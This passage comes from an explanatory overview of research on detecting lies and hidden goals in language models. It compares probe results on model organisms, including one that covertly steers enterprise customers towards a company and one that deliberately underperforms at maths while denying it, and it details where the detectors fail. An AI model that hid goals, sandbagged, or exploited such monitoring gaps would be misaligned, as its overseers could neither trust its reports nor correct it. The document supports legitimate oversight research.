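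The hidden-goal test used eight model organisms based on Qwen3.6 27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied a goal it had and goals it didn't have, and the probe had to distinguish the false denials from the true ones without access to the written reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed at maths.

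However, a much simpler method did about as well. The team compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and to denying that its reply was untruthful. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. So a model may deny its goal and still shift its probabilities towards a confession when someone asks about the denial. For these models, most of the success may come from asking a good follow-up question.

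The 0.997 came from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power. The model did this only when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a cut-off that flagged 2% of honest denials. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, about one alarm in 22 would be correct, the same as in the earlier example, because both percentages are twice as high.

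For users on the free tier, training had kept the model close to its original behaviour, and the model also denied having the goal. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.75 in this setting. At a cut-off that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 2% of the false ones, no better than flagging answers at random.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona in some sense believes that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly found no lie. It would likewise find none in the persona selection model's example of a switch to a character who doesn't know the answer. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would still get a false picture of what it does for enterprise customers.

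The team offers a similar explanation for the maths model, namely that it doesn't represent itself as underperforming when someone asks about it. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The rise fits their explanation, but the example also makes the model's denial contradict the transcript, which is what the probe had learned to detect. Cooney and colleagues did find that such models reason about underperforming while they solve maths problems, but a model might do this and still not connect it with a general question about its own conduct.

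### Why the two studies disagree

The contrast between "near chance" and "up to 0.997" exaggerates the disagreement. Cooney and colleagues' "near chance" refers to balanced accuracy at a fixed cut-off, while 0.997 is the best AUROC for any single model. A fairer comparison sets their AUROC of 0.75 for both probes against Hollinsworth and colleagues' median of 0.908. Several differences could account for the remaining gap:

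| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the probes | Simple facts, or questions about cities | 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources |
| What the probe reads | One layer | Six layers, in some probes over many tokens |
| Follow-up question | None, or the model's own "yes" or "no" | "Yes" and "No" written in and compared |
| Choice of test cases | Lies that show in the reasoning | Such lies, and honest denials whose reasoning raised no suspicion |

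More varied training data probably helped. In a separate test, agents had secret instructions to carry out a second, harmful task, and the probes kept improving as the training set grew to its full size. The best probe for those agents had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly better than a language model that read their actions (0.977). But those agents were following instructions, and the study doesn't show how the amount of training data affects probes for hidden goals.

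The model's own probabilities matched the probe on hidden goals without any probe training. This suggests that the follow-up question and the choice of test cases may matter as much as the 163,016 transcripts. Running Cooney and colleagues' "Did You Lie" probe on the same selected denials, with both answers written in, would help show how much each difference matters.

### Which answers count as lies?

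Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that more training data didn't help lie detectors recognize new kinds of lie. Their paper, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August, used about 200,000 answers from 12 settings that give a model a reason to lie, such as a threat to shut down a chess program if it plays too well. They trained Gemma 3 models, rather than probes, to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. On kinds of lie that were in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above what the same model achieved when simply asked. Combining more kinds of lie in training didn't close the gap.

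The labels may be part of the problem. The team first recorded what each model said under neutral conditions, then looked for contradictions when the model was under pressure. When another model reviewed the candidate lies with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by training on falsehoods that are evident from the transcript. That could be one reason varied data helped them more, although the two studies also used different kinds of detector.

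Hopkins and colleagues taught models to choose any answer marked with a star, then asked them to explain their choices. The models cited the content of the question and didn't mention the star, but it isn't clear that they were lying. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the reason for the choice, the model is inventing a plausible account, and there may be no state of lying for a probe to find. Personas create a different problem, because a model playing a company's press officer might represent the company's story as true while in that role. A detector trained to call its answer a lie may then learn only to notice the change of role.

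*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes several cases in which the usual labels for lying look wrong. One comes from an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, in which the user asks a multiple-choice question, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. The benchmark would count that as a lie, but the model wasn't trying to deceive the user, since it disclosed that its answer was wrong.

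Small changes in a prompt can also decide whether a false statement is a lie. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, which would make the claim sincere. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. In MASK scenarios, the model almost always returned to its real identity when told it could stop role-playing, so a false answer there may be closer to acting than to lying.

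The paper also distinguishes reflexive from strategic deception. A stick insect fools birds without any idea of what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the insect. A detector could do very well on one kind of deception and miss the other. Testing this would require reliably labeled examples of strategic lies, and the paper argues that researchers don't yet have enough.

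### How laboratories regard these tools

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, three Google DeepMind researchers say they think even a weak detector could help reduce the risks from deceptive models. But they want evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before a lab takes a major step based on its results, such as pausing a deployment. They consider existing workarounds, such as taking labels from a model's written reasoning, valuable but insufficient on their own. In the study Anthropic published, Hopkins and colleagues likewise warn that high scores on familiar kinds of lies overstate what a detector can catch.

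Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly think a lie detector could usefully add to other evidence in an audit, but they don't think current ones can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, go further and recommend probes for every deployment of a potentially risky model, mainly because they cost much less than having another large model read everything.
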